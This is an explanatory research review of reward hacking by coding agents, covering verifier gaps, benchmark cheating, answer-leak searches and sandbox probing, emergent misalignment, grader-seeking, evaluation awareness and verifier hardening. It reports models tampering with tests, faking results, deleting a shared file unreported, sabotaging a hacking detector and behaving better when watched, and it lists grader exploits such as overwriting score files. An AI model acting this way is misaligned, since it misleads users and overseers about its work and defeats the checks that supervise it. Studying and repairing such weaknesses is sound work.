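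Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and style. A private script that one person will run twice doesn't need to meet those rules, and for that person the first row of the table may be almost all that matters. So the size of the verifier's error depends on who is asking for the code, even if the patch and the tests stay the same.

### Programs too long to read

The human fixes in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. But coding agents also write whole programs that few people would check line by line. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

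The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

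Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran on, but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of the program to keep improving.

The gap also grew with the length of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways and some long ones split easily into separate parts.

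Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it isn't hacking in the sense used so far, because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A programmer who ran out of time might leave a similar gap, since the hidden tests are harder. But a user who trusted the visible tests would be misled whatever the cause of the gap.

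One of the few clear exploits came from an agent that had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers in that table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup version because it scored higher on the visible tests. Repeatedly picking the version with the best test score was enough to favor a hack, even though nobody was training the model at this point.

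The same group had found a similar pattern in code for graphics processors. Agents tried to speed up a single operation, and the researchers then put the new code into a complete AI model to see whether the model trained faster. In 26.4% of cases after 10 steps of optimization, the operation ran faster in isolation but the model didn't train faster. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. Again, these aren't all hacks, because a real improvement to one operation makes little difference if that operation takes up little of the running time.

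Human supervision reduces the gap but doesn't close it. Claude Opus 4.6 had built another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, under human supervision and using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so it couldn't reveal this. (Half of the hidden tests came from that same suite, so 83.3% probably flatters the compiler.)

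### Requests that benchmarks leave out

All the tasks so far come with tests, and most of METR's are fixes to existing code. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of real requests to coding agents ask for something other than fixing a reported issue. People also use the agents to explore unfamiliar code, write tests and plan a program's structure. The 70% figure comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the one who ran the alignment experiments above).

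This is distribution shift, so it comes on top of verifier error. It may be small if skills carry over, and the studies of transfer between coding benchmarks found that they often do. But Xie and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on fixing issues don't reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries.

The 70% figure also doesn't mean that 70% of requests are hard to check. A developer can check a new test by confirming that it fails before a known fix and passes after it. There is no such check for an explanation of how a program works or a plan for restructuring it. METR's 2025 study could use only tasks for which developers had written plenty of tests, and METR notes that those tasks may have been more clearly defined than most.

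In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders assessed the results by hand, using the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

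Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because someone still has to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced numbers would have accepted it.

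Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. A customer who chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

The tasks come from one small organization, and many of them involve research or design. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. So Epoch's results are stronger evidence about the limits of benchmarks in general than about code that passes its tests.

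### Scores inflated by cheating

A model can also score well on a benchmark by cheating. NIST has collected several cases. METR saw models edit the tests or the scoring code, or find an existing solution that evaluators used to check the models' work. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models searching the web for benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents exploiting the same leak in the project history that Xiaomi found.

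Even in METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub in several attempts, because the projects were public. METR searched for such attempts and excluded them, which is practical with 18 tasks but takes much more work with thousands.

NIST points out that cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. Suppose one model solves 50% of the tasks without cheating, while a second solves 45% and looks up the answers to another 10%. The second model scores 55% and ranks first, but it would be less useful on a new problem, where it has no answer to look up.

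Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, and NIST reports that some leading models cheated on most of them. More capable models generally cheated more. This seems to conflict with SpecBench, where Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. The tasks may explain the difference. Every SpecBench task can be done, so a stronger model has a better chance of passing honestly. On an impossible task, a stronger model can score higher only by being better at cheating.

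NIST's examples show that inflated scores occur in several kinds of evaluation, but they don't show how large the inflation is overall. Most of the examples are from 2025, and evaluators have since closed some of the loopholes.

### Better tests and human review

Optimists can reply that developers should test for more of what users want. This is easy for some of the flaws in METR's table. Three of the four passing patches had formatting or type errors, and all four had too few tests. Ordinary programming tools can detect those errors and measure how much of the new code a patch's own tests run, so a developer could add both checks to a verifier.

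Documentation and readability are harder to check, because a program can confirm that a comment exists but not that it helps. Developers would need a person or a second model to judge whether it does. METR leaves open how well models can judge this, and says the answer will partly determine whether the gap is a lasting obstacle.

More tests don't always narrow the gap, though. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, as the hidden ones do. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that extra tests help when the agent could have done the work but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult for it.

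Another reply is that users don't accept code just because it passes its tests. They also run it, read it and ask for changes. METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable patches, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

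METR estimates that someone who took over a passing patch would spend 26 minutes on it instead of 78. Some of that saving may go into writing requests, reading patches and discarding bad ones. In the early 2025 trial that the 18 tasks came from, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

Human review also works best on short patches. A maintainer can notice that 17 changed lines don't solve the problem, but nobody is likely to read a 50,000-line program as carefully. So users have to rely most on the tests for the longest tasks, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest gaps.

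### Newer models

Much of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced. METR's 2025 study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the maintainers METR worked with saw no work from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. SpecBench used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Only Epoch's November grading covers the leading models at the end of 2026.

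Some evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. Code quality improved between the last two Anthropic models in METR's study, and stronger models did better on SpecBench's hidden tests, although even the best still had a gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a "cleaner code style," which shows that the company treats style as something to improve, but a product announcement is weaker evidence than a blind review.

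If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model improved from 65% to 82% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the remaining set harder, so the averages understate progress.

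Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. Pessimists would expect this from heavy training against automatic checks. But his account is one commentator's impression, and it can't show that training caused the problem. Fable 5.2's higher score on Epoch's tasks also suggests that a model can reach the same benchmark level and do better in real work.

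## Do shortcuts learned in training reappear in deployment?

Suppose a coding agent learns in training to look for the official fix in a project's history. After release, the habit may not appear, because nothing in users' repositories triggers it. It may instead recur on similar work, where the agent searches a user's disk for a finished answer rather than working one out. Or it may lead to other misconduct, such as sabotaging code meant to monitor the agent.

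A released model's parameters no longer change, so a shortcut learned in training doesn't fade when it stops being rewarded. The model still takes it when a request looks enough like training to trigger it. If an agent takes a shortcut in 4% of training attempts, and after release takes it at the same rate in sessions that resemble training and never in others, its overall rate is 1% when a quarter of sessions resemble training and 3.6% when nine in ten do. More realistic training environments, the optimists' main remedy for distribution shift, increase the share of sessions that resemble training, so they carry shortcuts into deployment along with skills.

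Whether a shortcut reappears also depends on whether the agent has an opportunity to use it. The model can't reach hidden tests in training, but an agent working in a user's repository can see and edit the tests there. An agent that learned to edit tests in a few badly built environments may be able to do it in almost every real project.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what nine models do when the answer has been removed. Gui gave them 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection that shares nothing with the public benchmarks where others had caught models copying fixes. Gui blocked the network, removed later versions from each project's history, and let the models read files but not change them. Each model tried each task three times.

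Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, usually after getting stuck on a legitimate attempt. Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a model looked for later versions in the project's history or tried to download the fix. At the next, it read the internal storage of git, the system that records the history, where deleted versions can remain. At the highest, it searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests, and tested the sandbox's limits.

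One run by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went through all three. The task was to fix a timing bug in Linux's networking code. The model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, and that because benchmarks often copy the full repository, the fix might still be there. It checked for leftover versions, tried to reach the Linux project's website and searched the disk for cached source code before settling on a plan of its own.

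No model made such attempts on two of the 20 tasks, which were to correct a malformed email address in a file header and to add a file-type label. As the two-strategy model predicted, the attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks. But Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between tries, and the reward for a task that no model ever solves wouldn't vary, so the "hard" tasks are those that models solve only some of the time. Gui also picked tasks hard enough to provoke hacking, so the results are a poor guide to how often models do this in everyday work.

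Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible because Xiaomi found the same leak in its own containers, and a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was among those that searched. Learning the shortcut in training would also explain why the models kept trying something that could not work. But Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks, and there are other possible causes. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had already fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file, which a human programmer might also do and many users would welcome.

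Users would be less pleased by the disk searches, which on a programmer's own computer could reach unrelated projects and stored passwords. Blocking the network may not prevent these searches, since other audits that Gui cites found that models without network access still tried shortcuts. Prompts that named the forbidden sources did reduce the number of attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. The only behavior Gui's classification flagged in its runs was looking at installed packages during a task about a build failure, which any engineer would do. So a capable coding model need not have the habit, though the experiment doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training prevented it. Gui tested no GPT or Qwen models.

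### Cheating on ordinary work

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers more developers and tasks that look less like a coding benchmark. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

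Cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. All three companies train on checkable work, so that training doesn't make a high rate unavoidable. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating.

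The tracker's implications for training are less clear. Nobody outside the companies knows which shortcuts each model practiced in training, so a model that cheats in one of these scenarios could be repeating a learned shortcut or finding a new one. The scenarios also have to offer a chance to cheat, which many real requests don't, so 62.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary sessions. The result also depends on what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute counts only actions that go outside a test's permitted scope or break its rules. It uses a language model to find them and treats its rates as lower bounds because the model misses some.

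The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, claims more than the cheating rates show. Those rates can't establish whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse conduct on large ones.

There is plenty of evidence from real use, but it is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, sorted by a language model. It labels 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking, 45 as test tampering, and 1,566 as overeagerness, where the agent did more than the user had asked. The total number of sessions is unknown, so the complaints can't show how often each problem occurs. Successful shortcuts are also the failures users are least likely to notice, so they may be reported less often than obvious ones such as a deleted folder.

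Agents can also pick up shortcuts after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments using six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected."

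The effect persisted when Vaid moved agents to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating and then see a much higher rate when they work in teams, even without further training.

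### From cheating to sabotage

Researchers had reason to fear the third outcome before anyone tested whether reward hacking causes it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models began to produce malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in general.

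Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could do the same. The researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained and gave it information about how to cheat. In some runs they used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on invented articles and notes that treat some claim as fact. The documents described ways to fool a test suite, such as ending the program early with the exit code that signals success. In other runs they put the information in the prompt. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these tricks worked there.

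The model learned to reward hack, as expected. At about the same point in training, it got worse on every test of misalignment, though nobody had trained it to show the behaviors being tested. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to be aligned while its reasoning showed otherwise. When the researchers asked it, working as a coding agent, to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the detector in 12% of attempts.

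Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The safety training carried over only to settings that resembled it, because safety training is subject to distribution shift just as skills are. A developer who tested the model only with chat questions would have concluded that the problem was gone. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacking.

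The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this environment. The model still hacked in nearly every attempt, but misalignment at the end of training was 75% to 90% lower. The likely explanation is that hacking with permission breaks no rule, so rewarding it doesn't imply that the model is a rule-breaker. If the prompt asks for a working program and the model is rewarded for faking one without permission, training reinforces breaking the rules, and in the text the model learned from, people who break rules in one way often break them in others.

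Inoculation limits how far a shortcut spreads to other behavior, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. If a model hacks in nearly every training attempt and users' projects look like its training tasks, the only safeguard left is that users' prompts don't give it permission to hack. Later work cited by Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that some unwanted generalization can survive inoculation.

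### Hacking without malice

In 2026, another group of researchers tried to reproduce the spread with reinforcement learning alone. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large and varied set of coding environments with loopholes, and never told the models about the loopholes.

Both models began hacking frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The researchers built an environment whose tests couldn't be overwritten, expecting that the model would have to study each one, but it replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. The habit also carried over to new settings. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the originals on several outside tests, including a chess game against a strong engine.

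But the shortcuts carried over inconsistently. In a maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. When they did look, they found it and exploited it. Usually they tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. The researchers concluded that training had taught the models a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to maximize reward.

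Broad misconduct hardly appeared. On Anthropic's six misalignment tests, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by reversing inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that hacking was a sign of a broken, dangerous model. Hacking dipped but soon recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change.

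| | Anthropic, 2025 | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Finished, released models |
| How the model learned of the hacks | Invented documents or the prompt | By trial and error during training |
| Coding environments | Anthropic's production environments | Public and purpose-built ones |
| Kinds of hack | A few tricks that worked on any task | Many, often specific to the task |
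| Broad misalignment | On every test | Almost none |

Any of the differences in the first four rows could explain the difference in the last, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The starting models can't be the whole explanation, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on ready-made examples, using the method of Betley and colleagues. The starting models may still matter, because a released model has been through safety training that may already have separated cheating on tests from an intent to harm people. Anthropic's model had no settled character that training would have had to change.

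Telling the model about the hacks beforehand might also contribute to misalignment. Documents that describe "reward hacking" as a single thing could lead the model to treat each trick as an instance of one trait, rather than just a way to get through a task, and the model's training data may associate that trait with other bad ones. Anthropic also found misalignment in runs that used only a prompt, so the invented documents aren't necessary, but the prompt may also lead the model to group the tricks together.

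The finding on the variety of hacks supports the same conclusion, though it surprised the researchers, who had expected varied hacks to generalize more widely because a model can't simply memorize them. The reverse may be true. A model that uses one trick on every task could come to "see itself" as a cheat, while a model with thirty tricks learns when each one works. This explanation came after the results, and it is hard to distinguish from the more mundane possibility that the training was too weak. Kimi in particular was difficult to train.

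A reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK institute falls in between. They used open models, programming-contest problems and only three hacks, and they did describe the hacks beforehand. The models hacked consistently, but misalignment appeared in some runs and not others, at low rates. So the spread that Anthropic found is real but depends on conditions that nobody has pinned down. (The published record probably overstates how easily it happens, because an experiment in which a model cheats and then behaves normally makes a less interesting paper.)

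### Models that work for the grader

A model may learn in training to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This habit is broader than a set of tricks and involves no malice, and the model can carry it out of training. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to help, so the two can't be told apart by their test scores.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) traces this kind of reasoning through part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model increasingly wrote about how its work would be scored or monitored, even when the task mentioned neither. In some environments it searched the files for a grader it assumed must exist. In at least one environment, the share of such attempts rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer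 reasoning doesn't explain the increase. OpenAI found no sign of the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment, but this is only weak evidence about what hacking leads to, since successful hacks were very rare in this part of training.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, instead changed what the model believed and observed how it behaved. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's stated that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then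 faced the same situation, in which they could complete the task only by breaking a promise they had made to their supervisor.

| Share of attempts that broke the promise | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in o3's training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in o3's training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference measures reward-seeking, or how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model that cared only about keeping its promise would show a difference near zero, and so would one that never kept promises. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in documents because a capable model might disbelieve them in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

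They found a milder version of the trend in ordinary programming style. The documents described, for instance, users who prefer one way of writing a loop and a grader that prefers another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on. The result changed comparatively little over training when the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more suggestible.

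Training on reward hacks made GPT-OSS 120b's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs shifted behavior by 86 percentage points on average in a version that had learned to hack, compared with 33 in the original. This result fits well with the 2026 experiments in which models learned to cheat without becoming malicious. Character tests would not detect the change, because they offer no obvious reward to pursue.

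These o3 versions had no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the figures don't describe a product. The method also has side effects. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Some models also recognized that they were being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and the grader as a test and wrote the code the way users preferred, which is what a reward-seeker would do if it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty to users.

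Safety training may not remove a model's tendency to seek reward, because the model can pass the training by revising its guess about what gets rewarded. In a test with an impossible coding task, OpenAI found reasoning about graders and oversight in 62.1% of attempts before the later stages of o3's training and in 58.3% after them. In another test, where the model could falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model's motives had improved or it had learned not to write them down.

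The same reasoning appears in real use, but rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. A model that behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check may behave worse for users whenever it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody will.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI studied part of o3's training, during which the model became more likely to write that it was in an alignment test when given one. It did so in 2% of attempts at the start and 20.6% by the end, although the training included no alignment tests.

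In November 2026, peralice measured the effect of adding a single line to the start of the prompt in one honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into taking a shortcut. The line was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths, which distorts comparisons between versions. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less than Fable 5.1, which is a real improvement, but with the line it cheated 87% less. A developer whose tests are easy to recognize would see a drop of about 87%, even if users get something closer to 40%.

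The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test. Let h be its cheating rate when it doesn't suspect one and l its rate when it does. Let a be the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, and d the share of real sessions that it mistakes for one. Then

> rate in use − rate in tests = (a − d) × (h − l)

Take h = 34% and l = 7%, and suppose the model suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real sessions. It would cheat in 12.4% of test runs and 31.3% of comparable real sessions, so the tests would understate the problem by 18.9 points. A perfect monitor wouldn't help, because the model really does behave better in the tests. If a equals d, the error disappears, which is a good reason to build tests out of real sessions. (The true h may be above 34%, since the honeypot was obvious enough that Fable 5.2 probably suspected a test in some runs without the extra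 line.)

The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, which peralice describes as very unlike normal work. Other environments might give a much smaller effect. On a Terminal-Bench 4 task with flawed grading, Fable 5.2 still cheated by tuning its program to the data used for scoring. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognizable traps.

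The added line may also have worked as an instruction. Saying that a benchmark measures *behavior* suggests that the score isn't what counts, so a model inclined to do the right thing might cheat less. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. OpenAI's Astra played chess in a test of "your ability" with a chess engine within reach, and it used the engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost all five. The original prompt may have been unfair, but Astra didn't disclose the engine in its final answer in any of the 20 games, which is odd if it interpreted the prompt as allowing it.

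A better experiment would compare several lines added to the prompt, such as one that names a speed benchmark and one that says the code will go to a customer. If only lines about testing reduce cheating, the model is reacting to being watched. If any line that clarifies the purpose reduces it, much of the apparent cheating comes from the model misunderstanding the request, and users could prevent it by writing better requests.

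*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures on how common this awareness is from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviewed transcripts from automated safety audits. In 43% of them, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The shares for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the awareness pushed those choices, or by how much. The model may have cheated less because it suspected a test, or it may have taken a risk because it thought nothing was real. The 43% figure gives some information about a in the formula above, but nobody can correct the audit's results for awareness without also knowing h − l.

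## Can verifiers be repaired as fast as models learn to exploit them?

A developer who finds a shortcut can close it, but the model keeps training in the meantime. Whether the repair comes in time depends on how fast the shortcut spreads, which the two-strategy toy model can estimate.

So far, the toy model's shortcut has always earned the reward. Now suppose a detector catches it with probability c and denies it the reward. The shortcut then earns 1 − c on average, while honest work still earns its pass rate s. Each training step multiplies the shortcut's odds against honest work by

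> e^(η(1 − c − s))

Use of the shortcut keeps growing whenever the share of shortcuts the detector misses (1 − c) is greater than the share of honest attempts that pass (s). To stop that growth, the detector has to catch more than 98% of shortcuts on the hard task, where honest work passes 2% of the time, but just over 5% on the easy task, where honest work passes 95% of the time.

A detector that doesn't meet the threshold still slows the spread of a shortcut. The table shows how long a shortcut takes to grow from 1% of attempts to a majority, with η = 1 as before.

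| Catch rate | Hard task (s = 0.02) | Easy task (s = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 5 steps | about 92 steps |
| 50% | about 10 steps | never, it shrinks |
| 90% | about 57 steps | never, it shrinks |
| 99% | never, it shrinks | never, it shrinks |

With a 90% catch rate, the developer has 57 steps instead of 5 to find and fix the hole. The model may also improve in that time. Once honest work passes more than 10% of the time, the shortcut starts to disappear even if the hole isn't fixed.

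Penalties lower the threshold. If a caught shortcut loses P points instead of getting zero, the detector needs to catch only (1 − s)/(1 + P) of them, which is 49% on the hard task when P = 1. But detectors also flag honest work by mistake. If that happens to 5% of honest attempts, honest work on the hard task earns about −0.03 on average, and the model would do better by handing in an empty patch.

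The developer can also raise s by choosing easier tasks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They gave it LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that let its code replace the function that ran the tests. When the model could solve 20% of the training problems at the start, all ten runs ended in hacking. When it could solve 49%, six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training twice as long on the easier problems changed little. The drawback is that developers most want models to learn tasks the models can't yet do.

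### Repair before training

Developers can close many holes before any model trains against the verifier. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes graders that treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. In each of the benchmark's 69 programming tasks, an agent works on one codebase through 5 to 15 substantial requests. Most of the tests are hidden, and the grader runs in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files.

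The grader rebuilds the program from its source code, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a ready-made program behind. The agent's code runs without permission to write the score or read the expected outputs, and the grader stops all the agent's processes before it computes the score. For speed tasks, the grader generates new inputs at grading time and uses different ones to check correctness and measure speed, so a program can't store answers during the correctness check and replay them when its speed is measured.

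Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own graders. Early versions had serious holes, including these:

| Attack | What it achieved | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrote the score file | Full credit | Pass the score through a channel the agent can't write to |
| A program read the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 test cases | Let only the system administrator's account read them |
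| A wrapper unpacked and ran the official version of the program the agent had to write | Full credit | Scan every file the agent can write, including compressed ones |
| A cache returned stored outputs for repeated inputs | A 194-fold speedup, against 38-fold for the reference solution | Change the inputs on every timed call |

They tested each repair against the attack and against the reference solutions. The second test matters because a repair can easily reject correct work. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the AI-written repair tests rejected the correct fix.

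The hidden tests also caught honest mistakes. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

These repairs cover only the attacks that Zeng and colleagues thought of. Engineers with at least five years' experience also reviewed each of the 69 tasks twice, which would be hard to do for the about 120,000 tasks that Xiaomi trains on.

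Fuzzing automates part of the search for verifier bugs. A program generates many kinds of wrong answer and records which ones the verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tests this on small verifiers with planted bugs. The buggy code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. That number fell to 26 when the verifier stopped treating printed text as a returned result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. For mathematics, the most useful repair was to require a clearly marked final answer, which cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28.

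Holes like these are easy to find. In each of 100 trials, a search through a fixed pool of answers needed at most four tries to find one that fooled the buggy mathematics verifier. A model in training makes hundreds of attempts per step, so it would soon find a hole like this.

Fuzzing also revealed a problem in math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses. But it couldn't parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it might reject right answers in formats that this test didn't include. The strict verifiers' perfect scores are also less impressive because the wrong answers and the strict checks came from the same study.

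An AI judge is harder to fuzz, because nobody can list all the texts that might fool it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta. Gaia2 tests AI assistants on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and calendars. Its verifier compares every change the assistant makes with a list of correct changes. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the assistant replies to. For free text, such as the reply itself, the verifier uses a language model to check whether the two versions are equivalent.

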